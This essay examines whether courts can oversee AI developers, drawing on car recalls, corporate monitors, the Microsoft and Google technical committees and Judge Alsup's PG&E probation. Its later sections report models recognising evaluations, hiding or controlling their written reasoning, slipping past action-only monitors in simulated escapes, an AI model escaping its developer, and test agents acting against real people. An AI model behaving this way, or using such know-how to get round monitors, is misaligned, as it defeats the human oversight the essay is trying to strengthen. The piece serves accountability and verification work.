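Ford replied that only NHTSA could order a recall, and that the agency had investigated the modules several times without finding a safety defect, according to Just Auto. That would normally be a strong defense, but Ballachey also found that Ford had concealed the problem from government inspectors. An agency's failure to find a defect is much weaker evidence of safety if the company withheld the evidence.

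The evidence of injury was disputed. The Center for Auto Safety's *Court Orders Ford To Recall 1.8 Million Vehicles In California For Stalling* put the increase in fatal crashes at 9 percent, while Trailer Life's *Judge Orders Ford Recall* said the plaintiffs never showed that the stalling had killed or injured anyone. Both could be right, because a higher crash rate across a million cars doesn't show which crashes were caused by stalling. The Center is an advocacy group and had an interest in the larger claim. The judge in the X-car case would probably have wanted stronger evidence of injury.

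Ballachey planned to have a court-appointed official decide when and how the recall would proceed. In January 2001 he approved a plan to reimburse owners who had already paid for new modules, which might cost Ford $100 million or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Ford to Pay for Faulty Ignition Part* (2001). In April he ordered Ford to replace the modules on what was by then an estimated 2 million vehicles. News On 6's *Judge orders Ford to replace faulty ignition switches* (2001) put the cost at $300 million. He declined the owners' request for about $3 billion in damages and ordered a new jury trial on the amount, as Trailer Life's *Judge Sets New Trial in Ford TFI Case* reported.

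Ford never carried out the recall as ordered. It said it would appeal, but later in 2001 it settled *Howard* along with similar suits in other states. It agreed to pay for modules that failed within 100,000 miles, including ones that owners had already replaced, but it didn't have to replace modules that still worked. The settlement helped owners outside California, which Ballachey's order could not have done, but it gave Californians whose modules hadn't failed less than the order had.

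*Howard* is still the most useful car case for Florida. A state judge applied a general consumer-protection law and ordered a company to change a product because the company had hidden a danger, even though a federal agency had declined to act. It helped that the fault was in one part that mechanics knew how to replace, whereas nobody can stop a language model from encouraging self-harm by replacing a single part.

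### Can a judge order a recall when an agency could?

The next, much bigger attempt involved Firestone tires that were coming apart on the highway. Many were on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Firestone recalled millions of tires in August 2000, but owners thought the recall left out other dangerous ones. They asked a federal court in Indianapolis to order a nationwide recall of the tires, and later of every Explorer from the 1991 to 2001 model years.

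Judge Sarah Evans Barker of the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana refused to order a recall in *In Re Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc* (2001). She held that federal law preempted, or displaced, any state law that would let a court do so. The federal statute sets detailed recall procedures, even requiring manufacturers to notify owners by first-class mail, and it lets NHTSA decide that a defect is too minor to require a recall. A judge who ordered one would be overruling the agency Congress put in charge of recalls.

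The owners argued that people were dying while NHTSA was deciding what to do. Barker acknowledged the "moral force" of this but told them to take the argument to NHTSA and Congress. She was also unsure whether state law allowed a recall, since *Howard* was the only example anyone could find. Her ruling did not affect the claims for damages. She thought the recall question was close enough to invite an immediate appeal.

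About ten weeks later, NHTSA made an initial finding that more of the tires were defective and got Firestone to agree to recall them. Public Citizen, the consumer group that is now suing the AI companies, could lobby the agency in 2001 when a court wouldn't help. Its president at the time, Joan Claybrook, congratulated NHTSA in *Public Citizen to NHTSA* (Claybrook, 2001) but noted that safety groups had been warning about these tires for more than a year.

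Two federal judges in California read the same statute differently. In *Kent v. DaimlerChrysler* (2002), owners said their Jeep Grand Cherokees could slip from park into reverse on their own. NHTSA was investigating the same problem, but Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero refused to dismiss the case because he saw no conflict between the lawsuit and the investigation.

In *Chamberlan v. Ford Motor Co* (2004), car owners sued Ford over intake manifolds, engine parts that cracked early. They alleged that Ford had offered free repairs almost exclusively to fleet buyers, such as taxi companies and police forces, and had kept quiet to everyone else. The owners brought their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the four nonprofits are using against the AI companies. Judge Claudia Wilken of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim go ahead.

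The judges disagreed partly about how to describe what the state was doing. Barker focused on recalls, in which states had never played much of a role. Wilken focused on road safety and dishonest business practices, which states have long policed, and treated a recall as just one possible remedy. She also pointed to a clause saying the federal remedies are "in addition to other rights and remedies" under state law. Barker thought that clause preserved only remedies that existed when Congress added recalls to the statute in 1974, and court-ordered recalls were not among them.

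Wilken's reading fits the clause better, because the clause contains no cutoff date. But her ruling and Spero's only let the lawsuits proceed. Neither judge ordered a recall, and the owners in *Chamberlan* said they might be seeking something less. The California decisions are therefore good authority for letting a case proceed, but they give a judge little support for ordering a recall of a million cars.

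AI companies can't yet use Barker's argument in the same form, because Congress has not set up a recall system for AI models that a judge could disrupt. If Congress creates an AI regulator, the wording of a clause like the one Barker and Wilken disagreed about could determine whether states may still ask their own courts to order more than the regulator requires.

### "Park it now"

In early 2014, GM recalled 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Charles and Grace Silvas of Texas had parked theirs, a 2006 Chevrolet Cobalt. They asked a federal judge for an emergency order requiring GM to send all the owners a "park it now" alert, which would say that the cars were too dangerous to drive until GM had repaired them.

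GM answered that the cars were safe as long as nothing else hung from the key, Lincoln Daily News reported. NHTSA had let the recall go ahead on that basis, even though it relied on millions of drivers to keep everything else off the key.

Judge Nelva Gonzales Ramos of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas denied the couple a preliminary injunction in *Silvas et al v. General Motors, LLC* (2014). Such an injunction is supposed to protect the people in the case until trial, and the Silvases were already safe from their own car. They said the alert would protect the Cobalt's resale value and make the roads safer for them, but Ramos wasn't persuaded that their rights depended on what GM told other owners, whom they didn't claim to represent.

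Her other reason was primary jurisdiction, the doctrine that lets a court wait for an expert agency to address an issue first. NHTSA was well into the recall and knew more about cars than she did, and the couple hadn't tried its procedure for requests like theirs.

The order would have cost GM very little compared with a halt to production. The request failed because the Silvases were private plaintiffs and a regulator was already handling the recall. An attorney general suing OpenAI avoids both problems, since a state sues for the public and no regulator is running a recall of ChatGPT. A single ChatGPT user who asked a court to order a warning to every other user would probably do no better than the Silvases.

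Ramos's confidence in NHTSA seems too high in hindsight. The agency had considered investigating airbag failures in these cars in 2007 and 2010, and decided against it both times. A fund that GM set up for victims eventually accepted 124 death claims. The judge may still have been right that NHTSA was better equipped than a court to run a recall in April 2014, but a court that defers to an agency can leave in place hazards the agency has missed.

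### Monitors for Toyota, GM and Takata

Carmakers have had outside monitors of the kind many plaintiffs want for AI companies. Prosecutors negotiated two of the three best-known monitors, and NHTSA obtained the third. No judge imposed any of them by ruling against a company.

Toyota's and GM's monitors came from deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company keeps certain terms for a few years. Toyota had misled the public about cars that accelerated by themselves, and paid $1.2 billion. GM had concealed the ignition-switch defect, and paid $900 million. Takata made airbags whose inflators could explode and spray metal at drivers and passengers. Its monitor came from a consent order, which was an agreement with NHTSA rather than a consent decree issued by a judge.

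| | Toyota | GM | Takata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the monitor | Agreement with prosecutors, 2014 | Agreement with prosecutors, 2015 | NHTSA consent order, 2015 |
| Monitor | David Kelley | Bart Schwartz | John Buretta |
| Main job | Review safety statements to the public and the reporting of defects | Review safety statements, the sharing of engineering data, and recalls | Check that Takata kept to the order, and help carmakers' recalls along |
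| Known result | Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2017 | Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2018 | Public reports on how many airbags carmakers had replaced |

All three were lawyers and former federal prosecutors. They could hire engineers and other specialists at the company's expense, but little is public about whom Kelley and Schwartz used or what those specialists found. Their main task was to check whether information about a danger reached the right people inside the company and was disclosed honestly, not to decide whether a brake or a switch was good enough. They were closer to the auditors in Illinois's AI law, who check whether a developer follows its own plan, than to the testers Florida seems to have in mind.

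Toyota's and GM's monitors reported privately. Prosecutors were satisfied and dropped the charges, but that doesn't show outsiders whether the cars became safer. The judges could do little about this. Prosecutors had filed both cases in New York, and in 2017 the federal appeals court there ruled, in a case involving the bank HSBC, that a trial judge had no general power to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement. It also kept the HSBC monitor's report secret. A monitor under a consent decree would answer to the judge, which is a strong reason for a state to insist on a decree.

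Takata's monitor left a much better public record. Buretta reported in November 2017 that carmakers had replaced fewer than half of the recalled inflators, and he pushed them to text, call and visit owners as well as send letters. The replacement rate rose in later years. It's impossible to say how much he contributed, since NHTSA and the carmakers were also working on it, but the rate was public. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017, in a deal that also called for a compliance monitor, and went bankrupt a few months later.

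Replaced airbags are easy to count, and a monitor overseeing an AI company could count some things too, such as the share of reported incidents the company has investigated or the number of models it released without the promised tests. Publishing those figures would be more useful than a confidential finding that the company's safety culture has improved.

### Cruise and the permit

Automated driving is the car technology most like an AI product, because the company changes the software every few weeks and nobody can list in advance everything the car will encounter on the road. But a company needs state permits to run driverless cars in California.

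Cruise, which GM controlled, had such permits for its robotaxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise hadn't at first shown them the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days later, Cruise also stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country, where California had no power over it.

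The regulator paused Cruise's cars 22 days after the accident. It didn't have to prove irreparable harm or post a bond, and no one argued over whether another car was likely to drag someone. The permit rules let it suspend the permits first and left Cruise to show that the cars were fit to return.

Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find out what had gone wrong, and a law firm to examine how it had dealt with officials. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed put. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that behavior and published the findings in January 2024. No judge had ordered any of this. Cruise paid for the audit itself because it needed regulators to trust it again, but that also meant it chose the auditor.

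In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the accident and accepted a $500,000 fine under another deferred prosecution agreement. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month. The fine was tiny for a company of Cruise's size, and the loss of its permits and the public's trust had already done the damage.

### Tesla's name, Tesla's software and Tesla's juries

Tesla sells cars that steer and brake by themselves but need an attentive driver. Regulators, injured people and disappointed customers have all taken action against the company over these cars, which allows a rough comparison of what each group can do.

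In July 2022, the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving." The DMV, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, threatened to suspend Tesla's licenses. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge, who hears cases for state agencies outside the ordinary courts, proposed a 30-day suspension. In December the DMV accepted the judge's finding against Tesla but gave the company time to fix its marketing. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it kept its licenses.

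That took more than three and a half years and mostly changed Tesla's wording, and it took a threat to stop sales in the company's biggest American market. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving." In January 2026 it dropped Autopilot as a standard feature on new cars in the United States, though it also had a commercial reason to steer buyers toward the more expensive system. The result is still relevant to AI products because Florida's complaint about ChatGPT is also largely about wording.

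NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, got Tesla to change its Autopilot software. The agency began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had run into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers, though it did not agree with the agency's analysis. Crashes continued, and four months later NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update worked. NHTSA could do this on its own initiative, whereas in court someone would usually have had to file a motion first.

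Juries have been less predictable. Two California juries cleared Tesla in 2023. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for a crash that killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla's share was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge let the verdict stand. The jury could not order a change to the software, and NHTSA had already obtained one, but a verdict of that size makes the next trial much riskier for Tesla.

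Perhaps for that reason, Tesla has settled other cases, including one about a crash with a fire truck, which it settled in September 2026 just before a jury could decide it (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case Right Before A Jury Could*, 2026). Such a settlement pays the people who sued, but it produces no public finding about the product and usually no promise to change it.

Customers who felt deceived have had the most trouble in court. In October 2026, a federal appeals court revoked permission for Californians to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that they had no proof that everyone in the group saw the same statement on Tesla's website about its cars' hardware.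 The DMV challenged much the same marketing without having to show which buyers had read which statements. Parents who relied on OpenAI's assurances about teenagers could face the same difficulty if they sued as a group, but a state attorney general probably wouldn't.

Officials obtained the changes at Cruise and Tesla without an injunction. They could revoke a permit or license, or order a recall if the company refused to make one.

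## Can courts and their experts judge technical safety?

The agencies that dealt with Cruise and Tesla employ engineers, but a judge usually has a few law clerks, many of them recent law graduates, and has to rely on others for technical knowledge. Judges have handled technical issues fairly well when they gave experts a narrow question, and badly when they tried to write the engineering rules themselves.

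### Four ways to borrow an expert

| | What the person does | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's expert | Testifies for one side, if the judge finds the methods reliable | The side that hired the expert | Each side picks someone who agrees with it |
| Court-appointed expert | Studies a question, reports to both sides and answers their questions | In most civil cases, the parties, in shares the judge sets | Gives evidence but decides nothing |
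| Special master | Manages the exchange of evidence, recommends findings or supervises compliance | The parties, or a fund at stake in the case | Can rarely take over the main dispute without consent |
| Monitor | Checks whether a company is obeying an order | Usually the company | Has only the powers that the order grants |

Most technical evidence comes from the parties' own experts. A federal judge screens these experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge considers whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, according to FindLaw's *Assisting the Court*. Florida's courts have used much the same test since 2019.

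Courts may exclude experts on AI safety because many of their methods are new and have no known error rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A company's lawyer could quote that line to try to get the state's expert excluded, and the state could then use it to challenge the company's evidence that its model is safe.

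A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint another under Rule 706, even if nobody asks. Judges seldom do. In a Federal Judicial Center study, many saw an appointment as an extraordinary step and preferred to let the lawyers test each other's witnesses. When judges did appoint an expert, the testimony strongly influenced the result. The rule's drafters worried that such experts might acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility," according to *Court-Appointed Experts*, a chapter of *Understanding Evidence*. The judge can therefore decide not to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert.

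A special master, like the one in the Wren case, can do more than an expert witness. But *Rule 53. Masters* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a master hear trial issues only if the parties consent, an exceptional condition justifies it, or the job is an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages. Even then, the judge must decide any objection to the master's factual findings afresh, unless the parties agree otherwise.

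Federal judges also have a handbook, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Its fourth edition came out on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert, and the Federal Judicial Center lists computer science and artificial intelligence among the new subjects. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, and Laurie Hobart wrote the AI chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The chapter can help judges ask sensible questions about evidence that involves AI, such as what data a system learned from and how accurate it is, but it doesn't set a threshold for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release.

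### Four scientists and one question

In the early 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the silicone had given them immune system diseases. Some juries awarded millions of dollars before researchers had finished any large study of the question.

In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer of Birmingham, Alabama, who was managing the federal cases over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists under Rule 706 from toxicology, immunology, epidemiology and rheumatology. He wanted to know whether existing research showed that the implants caused disease. In July 1997 the panel spent three days at a hearing before him on the evidence (Business Insurance, 1997).

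After two years, the panel reported in December 1998 that the evidence so far did not show that the implants cause disease, according to California Healthline's *SILICONE IMPLANTS*. The scientists also agreed to testify on videotape so that federal courts could use their testimony without recalling them for each trial.

A few months later, the women's lawyers asked Pointer to dissolve the panel after learning that one of its doctors had dealings with a company that once made implants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*. Pointer kept the panel, but the dispute gave the losing side a reason to distrust its findings. Fuller disclosure at the start would have been an easy way to avoid that.

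Robert Jones, a judge in Oregon, got help faster by giving his advisers a narrower task, which was to help him decide whether the plaintiffs' experts had used sound methods. He ruled before the end of 1996. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, examines both efforts.

Pointer's panel worked well because scientists could look for the answer to its question in published studies of women with and without implants. A court could ask a similar panel whether long conversations with a chatbot increase the risk of self-harm, once enough studies exist. A panel could not assess a model that a company has not yet trained this way, because there would be no studies of it to review.

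The panel's question was also limited to the diseases in the lawsuits. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and in 2019 the manufacturer Allergan recalled the textured implants most closely associated with it. The panel had not been wrong about the diseases it considered, but people can easily mistake a finding that a product doesn't cause one kind of harm for a finding that it is safe.

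### Microsoft and the surrogate judge

Judge Jackson, who had decided the X-car case, later tried to refer a difficult software dispute to a law professor. A 1995 consent decree barred Microsoft from making computer manufacturers license another product to get Windows, but let the company develop "integrated products." The government said Microsoft broke the decree by requiring manufacturers to take its web browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft said the browser was part of Windows.

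Jackson found the decree too ambiguous to hold Microsoft in contempt. In December 1997 he appointed Lawrence Lessig, an expert on internet law, as special master to oversee the exchange of evidence and propose findings on the facts and the law. The Justice Department defended the choice by arguing that the case needed a lawyer who understood technology. According to *Microsoft Appeals Decision to Keep Special Master*, Microsoft accused Lessig of bias, citing emails he had sent to Netscape, its main rival in browsers.

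An appeals court halted Lessig's work in February 1998 and ended it in June. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), Judge Stephen Williams wrote that Jackson had in effect imposed "a surrogate judge" on the parties. He considered the meaning of the decree a legal question, and any complexity in the case a reason for an experienced judge to hear it. For technical help, Williams preferred an expert under Rule 706, because both sides could cross-examine the expert in open court. He did not object to masters who manage evidence or supervise compliance.

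Williams also wrote that courts are "ill equipped to evaluate the benefits of high-tech product design." Under his reading of the decree, a judge would mostly defer to Microsoft's design choices. OpenAI could quote this against a judge who wanted to redesign ChatGPT. But Williams was interpreting a decree about competition, and nobody had claimed that Internet Explorer was harming its users.

The injunction in that case had shown how easily an order about software can fail to achieve its purpose. The government had wanted manufacturers to be free to refuse the browser's code. Microsoft replied that Windows wouldn't run without it, and the two sides agreed that Microsoft could comply by letting manufacturers hide the browser's icon. The code stayed in Windows, and anyone could still open the browser with four lines of programming.

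### Three engineers and a late manual

The government won a broader antitrust case against Microsoft, and the resulting judgments of November 2002 used technical experts differently. One term required Microsoft to document its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers, so that other companies could make servers that worked with Windows. The judgments also set up a three-member technical committee to help check compliance. Each side chose one member, those two chose the third, and Microsoft paid all three.

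The members, Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter, had access to Microsoft's source code, the human-readable instructions from which it builds Windows. They hired engineers who tried to write working software from the documents alone, to test whether a competitor could. The committee also hired one consulting firm to review how Microsoft identified its protocols and another to search the source code for any it had missed, according to *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007).

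The committee was good at finding faults, but Microsoft was slow to fix them. The Justice Department's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006) records that the committee reviewed 58 of Microsoft's corrections in early 2006 and found that five fully solved the problem. Microsoft added senior engineers, and its success rate rose to about 66 percent in the latest batch. But the company concluded that fixing the documents one fault at a time would not work and decided to rewrite large parts of them.

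Everyone had expected the documents by February 2003. In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that they were still not complete and usable. "Practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with that part of the judgment, she wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2008). She extended the expiring provisions until November 2009. The government later sought at least 18 more months, and oversight ended in May 2011, three and a half years late.

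Kollar-Kotelly nevertheless called the committee one of the most successful parts of the judgments. Besides monitoring Microsoft, it had tested the company's work and suggested improvements, and even the states that had opposed creating it came to value it. She also noted that the plaintiffs had never asked her to find Microsoft in violation, because the parties kept negotiating a solution to each problem. The cooperation avoided a lot of litigation, but it probably also helped Microsoft be five years late without a penalty.

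The original judgment generally barred the committee from giving evidence in court, though the parties eventually agreed to an exception for part of its work. An AI monitor should be allowed to testify from the start so that the judge can hear its warnings and act on them.

### Google's committee of five

Judge Amit Mehta used a larger version of the committee after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. His order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), requires Google to share some search data with competitors and provides for five experts to help enforce it. They must have expertise in some mix of fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data security.

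The federal government, one group of states and Google each choose a member, and a majority of those three choose the other two. Unless the court makes an exception, members can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, or have advised either side in the case. They also can't work for those companies while they serve or for a year afterward.

The committee may interview Google's staff, copy documents, inspect systems and run its own experiments on the source code and algorithms. It reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and must tell them immediately if it suspects a violation. Google pays for the members and their staff, and it violates the judgment if it doesn't pay promptly, even during a disagreement.

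Mehta also left some technical choices for later. The plaintiffs, after consulting the committee, decide what privacy protections Google must apply before it hands over users' data. An order against an AI company could use the same arrangement to update a safety test as models change. But the order should specify what the test must measure, or the company will argue that the judge gave the experts power to invent new duties.

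The committee's job is still to enforce a judgment that Mehta wrote after two trials, not to decide whether Google's search engine is good for people. Courthouse News reported that Mehta called the committee an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department and was wary of refereeing small disputes. A state that wanted a similar committee for OpenAI would need its own engineers or consultants to act on the committee's findings.

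### Judge Alsup and a hundred million trees

The judges in the Microsoft and Google cases enforced terms about software after the parties had argued over those terms at length. Judge William Alsup of San Francisco proposed his own engineering rules to address a physical danger.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, began five years of criminal probation in January 2017, after a jury convicted it of crimes connected with a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. Alsup soon took over supervising the probation. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a century-old PG&E transmission tower and started the Camp Fire, the deadliest wildfire in the state's history. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter.

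In January 2019 Alsup proposed that PG&E immediately inspect its entire electrical grid and remove hazards posed by trees and bad equipment, KQED's *Judge Proposes Sweeping Measures to Stop 'PG&E-Inflicted' Wildfires* reported. The company would have until June 21 to finish that work, and would also have to cut power to unsafe lines in high winds.

PG&E answered that it would have to remove more than 100 million trees, employ 650,000 people full time and spend $75 billion to $150 billion, according to Utility Dive. The company had reason to choose alarming figures, and it reached them by assuming that Alsup wanted no risk of a tree touching a line. But he had no estimate of his own to compare with them. Federal prosecutors urged him to back off, and state officials warned that he would interfere with PG&E's regulators.

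Alsup retreated that spring. He held PG&E to its own wildfire plan, which the company expected to cost $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and told it to expect surprise inspections by its monitor, Mark Filip, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. He also barred PG&E from paying dividends until it met its tree-clearing goals. Alsup complained that the company had paid shareholders $4.5 billion while neglecting its spending on trees, KQED reported. A judge can compare shareholder payouts with maintenance spending without an engineering degree.

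Alsup's later orders had a better factual basis because the monitor's inspectors had examined trees in the field and found dangerous ones that PG&E's contractors had missed. In April 2020 he ordered the company to hire its own inspectors to check the contractors' work, according to SFBay's *Judge orders PG&E to keep all equipment records, hire tree inspection crew*. He imposed the final version in August after months of negotiation (Insurance Journal, 2020).

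Another fire in September 2020 may have started with a tree that PG&E had marked for removal and then left standing. The company used a computer model to decide where to shut off power in dangerous weather. The model accounted for wind, weather, land and moisture but not for how many hazardous trees remained near a line. Alsup proposed adding that number, and PG&E warned that the change would cause more blackouts, Courthouse News reported. He had found a gap in the model, but blackouts are dangerous too, especially for people who rely on medical equipment at home.

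In his closing report in January 2022, Alsup wrote that the effort to rehabilitate PG&E had failed and that the company would leave probation as a "continuing menace to California." By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during its five years on probation, and 113 people had died.

Some of those deaths came before the judge proposed anything, and nobody knows how many fires his orders prevented. Still, he was determined, had a monitor, and was supervising a convicted company whose hazard was visible from the road. A judge supervising an AI developer in a civil case would have less leverage, and the hazard would be much harder to inspect.

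### What an AI monitor would have to measure

A monitor can examine a model before release, watch what it does in use, and investigate after something goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), an AISI report that drew on 25 expert interviews, discusses how each of these could become harder as AI improves.

Even a simple test needs a large sample if the failure is rare. Suppose an auditor wants 95 percent confidence that Wren, the imaginary companion chatbot, encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations. The auditor would need about 15,000 test conversations with no failures, because a chatbot that fails once in 5,000 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in that many by luck. If Wren held a million conversations a day, it could pass the test and still fail up to 200 times daily.

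That calculation assumes that Wren behaves the same in a test as in a real conversation, which is no longer safe to assume of the best models. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its safety report on the model, that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass no matter how many conversations the auditor ran.

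Many developers use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than they anticipated.

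A court order that names one monitoring method could therefore become useless before it expires. It would be safer to require the company to show, every few months, that its monitor still catches planted examples of bad behavior. The auditor should also see records of real use, with users' identities removed, because an ordinary conversation contains fewer signs of a test that a model could detect.

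### Following a procedure and being safe

Courts are much better at judging what a company did than what its model will do, and a monitor asks about both.

| What the company did | What the model will do |
|---|---|
| Did it run the promised tests before release? | Do those tests predict how the model treats real users? |
| Did it investigate every reported incident within ten days? | Will the same failure return in another form? |
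| Did it cut off internet access during training? | Could the model find another way out? |
| Did executives see the bad results before they approved the release? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |

Supporters of court action can reply that a judge needs only the left-hand column. The court would require a credible process and make a senior executive swear that the company followed it and attach the test results. If the executive lied, the judge would have to rule on honesty, which courts do routinely. Horowitz thought trials were suited to finding out what happened between the parties, and Judge Wolin, who was not a chemist, wrote useful rules for retesting Barr's drugs.

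OpenAI has made this easier by describing such a process itself. On September 28, 2026, the day Florida filed its motion, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The paper covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of this training can continue. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard. A judge could order OpenAI to write the safety documentation before each run and have an outsider check that the evidence in it exists.

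The reply is persuasive for known dangers. An executive who has to swear to the results will find it harder to ignore a failed test, and the company's staff will know that their warnings may reach a judge. But an executive can honestly swear to the results of a test that missed the problem. PG&E could truthfully have reported that contractors had inspected a line even if they had missed a dangerous tree. The monitor found such trees through its own inspections, so an order for a sound process should also let the auditor run some tests that the company didn't choose. Otherwise the auditor may only check paperwork, which is a common complaint about the outside assessors of Meta's privacy program.

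### How could anyone verify a pause?

A pause should be easier to check than safety because it depends only on what the company did. But the court would first have to define "pause" in its order. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described OpenAI as pausing frontier training, while the company was pausing only some of its reinforcement learning. Both descriptions are fair in a news story, but a company facing daily fines would argue about the difference.

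OpenAI has built controls that would help. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI would therefore have trouble telling a judge that it could not stop quickly, but being able to stop a job doesn't prove that nobody restarted it later.

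To check that, a monitor could compare the activity records of each cluster of chips with the electricity bills. A large training run is hard to hide from someone with that access. Illinois's law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company using 100,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 29 days to reach that threshold, and would draw something like 100 megawatts the whole time.

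A monitor couldn't tell from electricity use alone whether a company was training a model, because the same chips also answer customers' questions. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, so training and customer use look alike from outside the building. The monitor would need job records that show whether the company was changing the model or only using it. The company would also have to disclose any chips it rents from others, including abroad.

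A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could also help the monitor check whether a company trained a model during a pause. On the first day of the pause, the company would give the monitor the fingerprint of every saved version of its newest models. If the company released a stronger model the week the pause ended, that model's file should match one of the fingerprints. If it didn't, the company would have to explain when it had trained the model.

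These methods would work best for a short, complete stop to large training runs. They would work poorly for the nonprofits' proposed ban on autonomous AI research, since thousands of small experiments don't stand out in the records. The company also can't use them to determine when it needs to stop. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers have become quicker to lock down their systems than to notice that they are losing control of them.

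### Who would do the work?

A judge looking for an AI auditor would have few candidates, perhaps specialist testing firms, university researchers, and nonprofits such as METR, which investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Large accounting firms can check whether a company followed its procedures, but few of their staff know how to get a dangerous reply out of a new model. AISI has the right experience, but it is part of the British government, so an American judge can't order it to help.

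Testing can also be dangerous in itself. During one of AISI's cyberattack tests in 2026, AI agents with internet access took action against real people outside the exercise. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most of its work by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those precautions would be expensive for a small firm. A judge should ask about an auditor's security before handing over a model that has already escaped from its developer.

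Conflicts of interest would shorten the list further. Many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. The six-month rule in the Google judgment would let a recent employee serve after a fairly short wait, although the judgment also forbids any conflict that could make a member unfair. An AI order should add an express ban on owning shares in the developer or its rivals. It should also bar the developer from cutting off an auditor's access to later models over a bad report, since a testing firm that depends on the same few developers for all its future work has a strong reason to soften its findings.

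Companies will object that an auditor could leak their secrets, but a judge could require AI auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, as Google's committee members do before they see its source code. Source code reveals less about an AI model, because the model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. An auditor learns more by running the model, including a version without its usual safeguards. The auditor can do that on the company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to hand over the weights.

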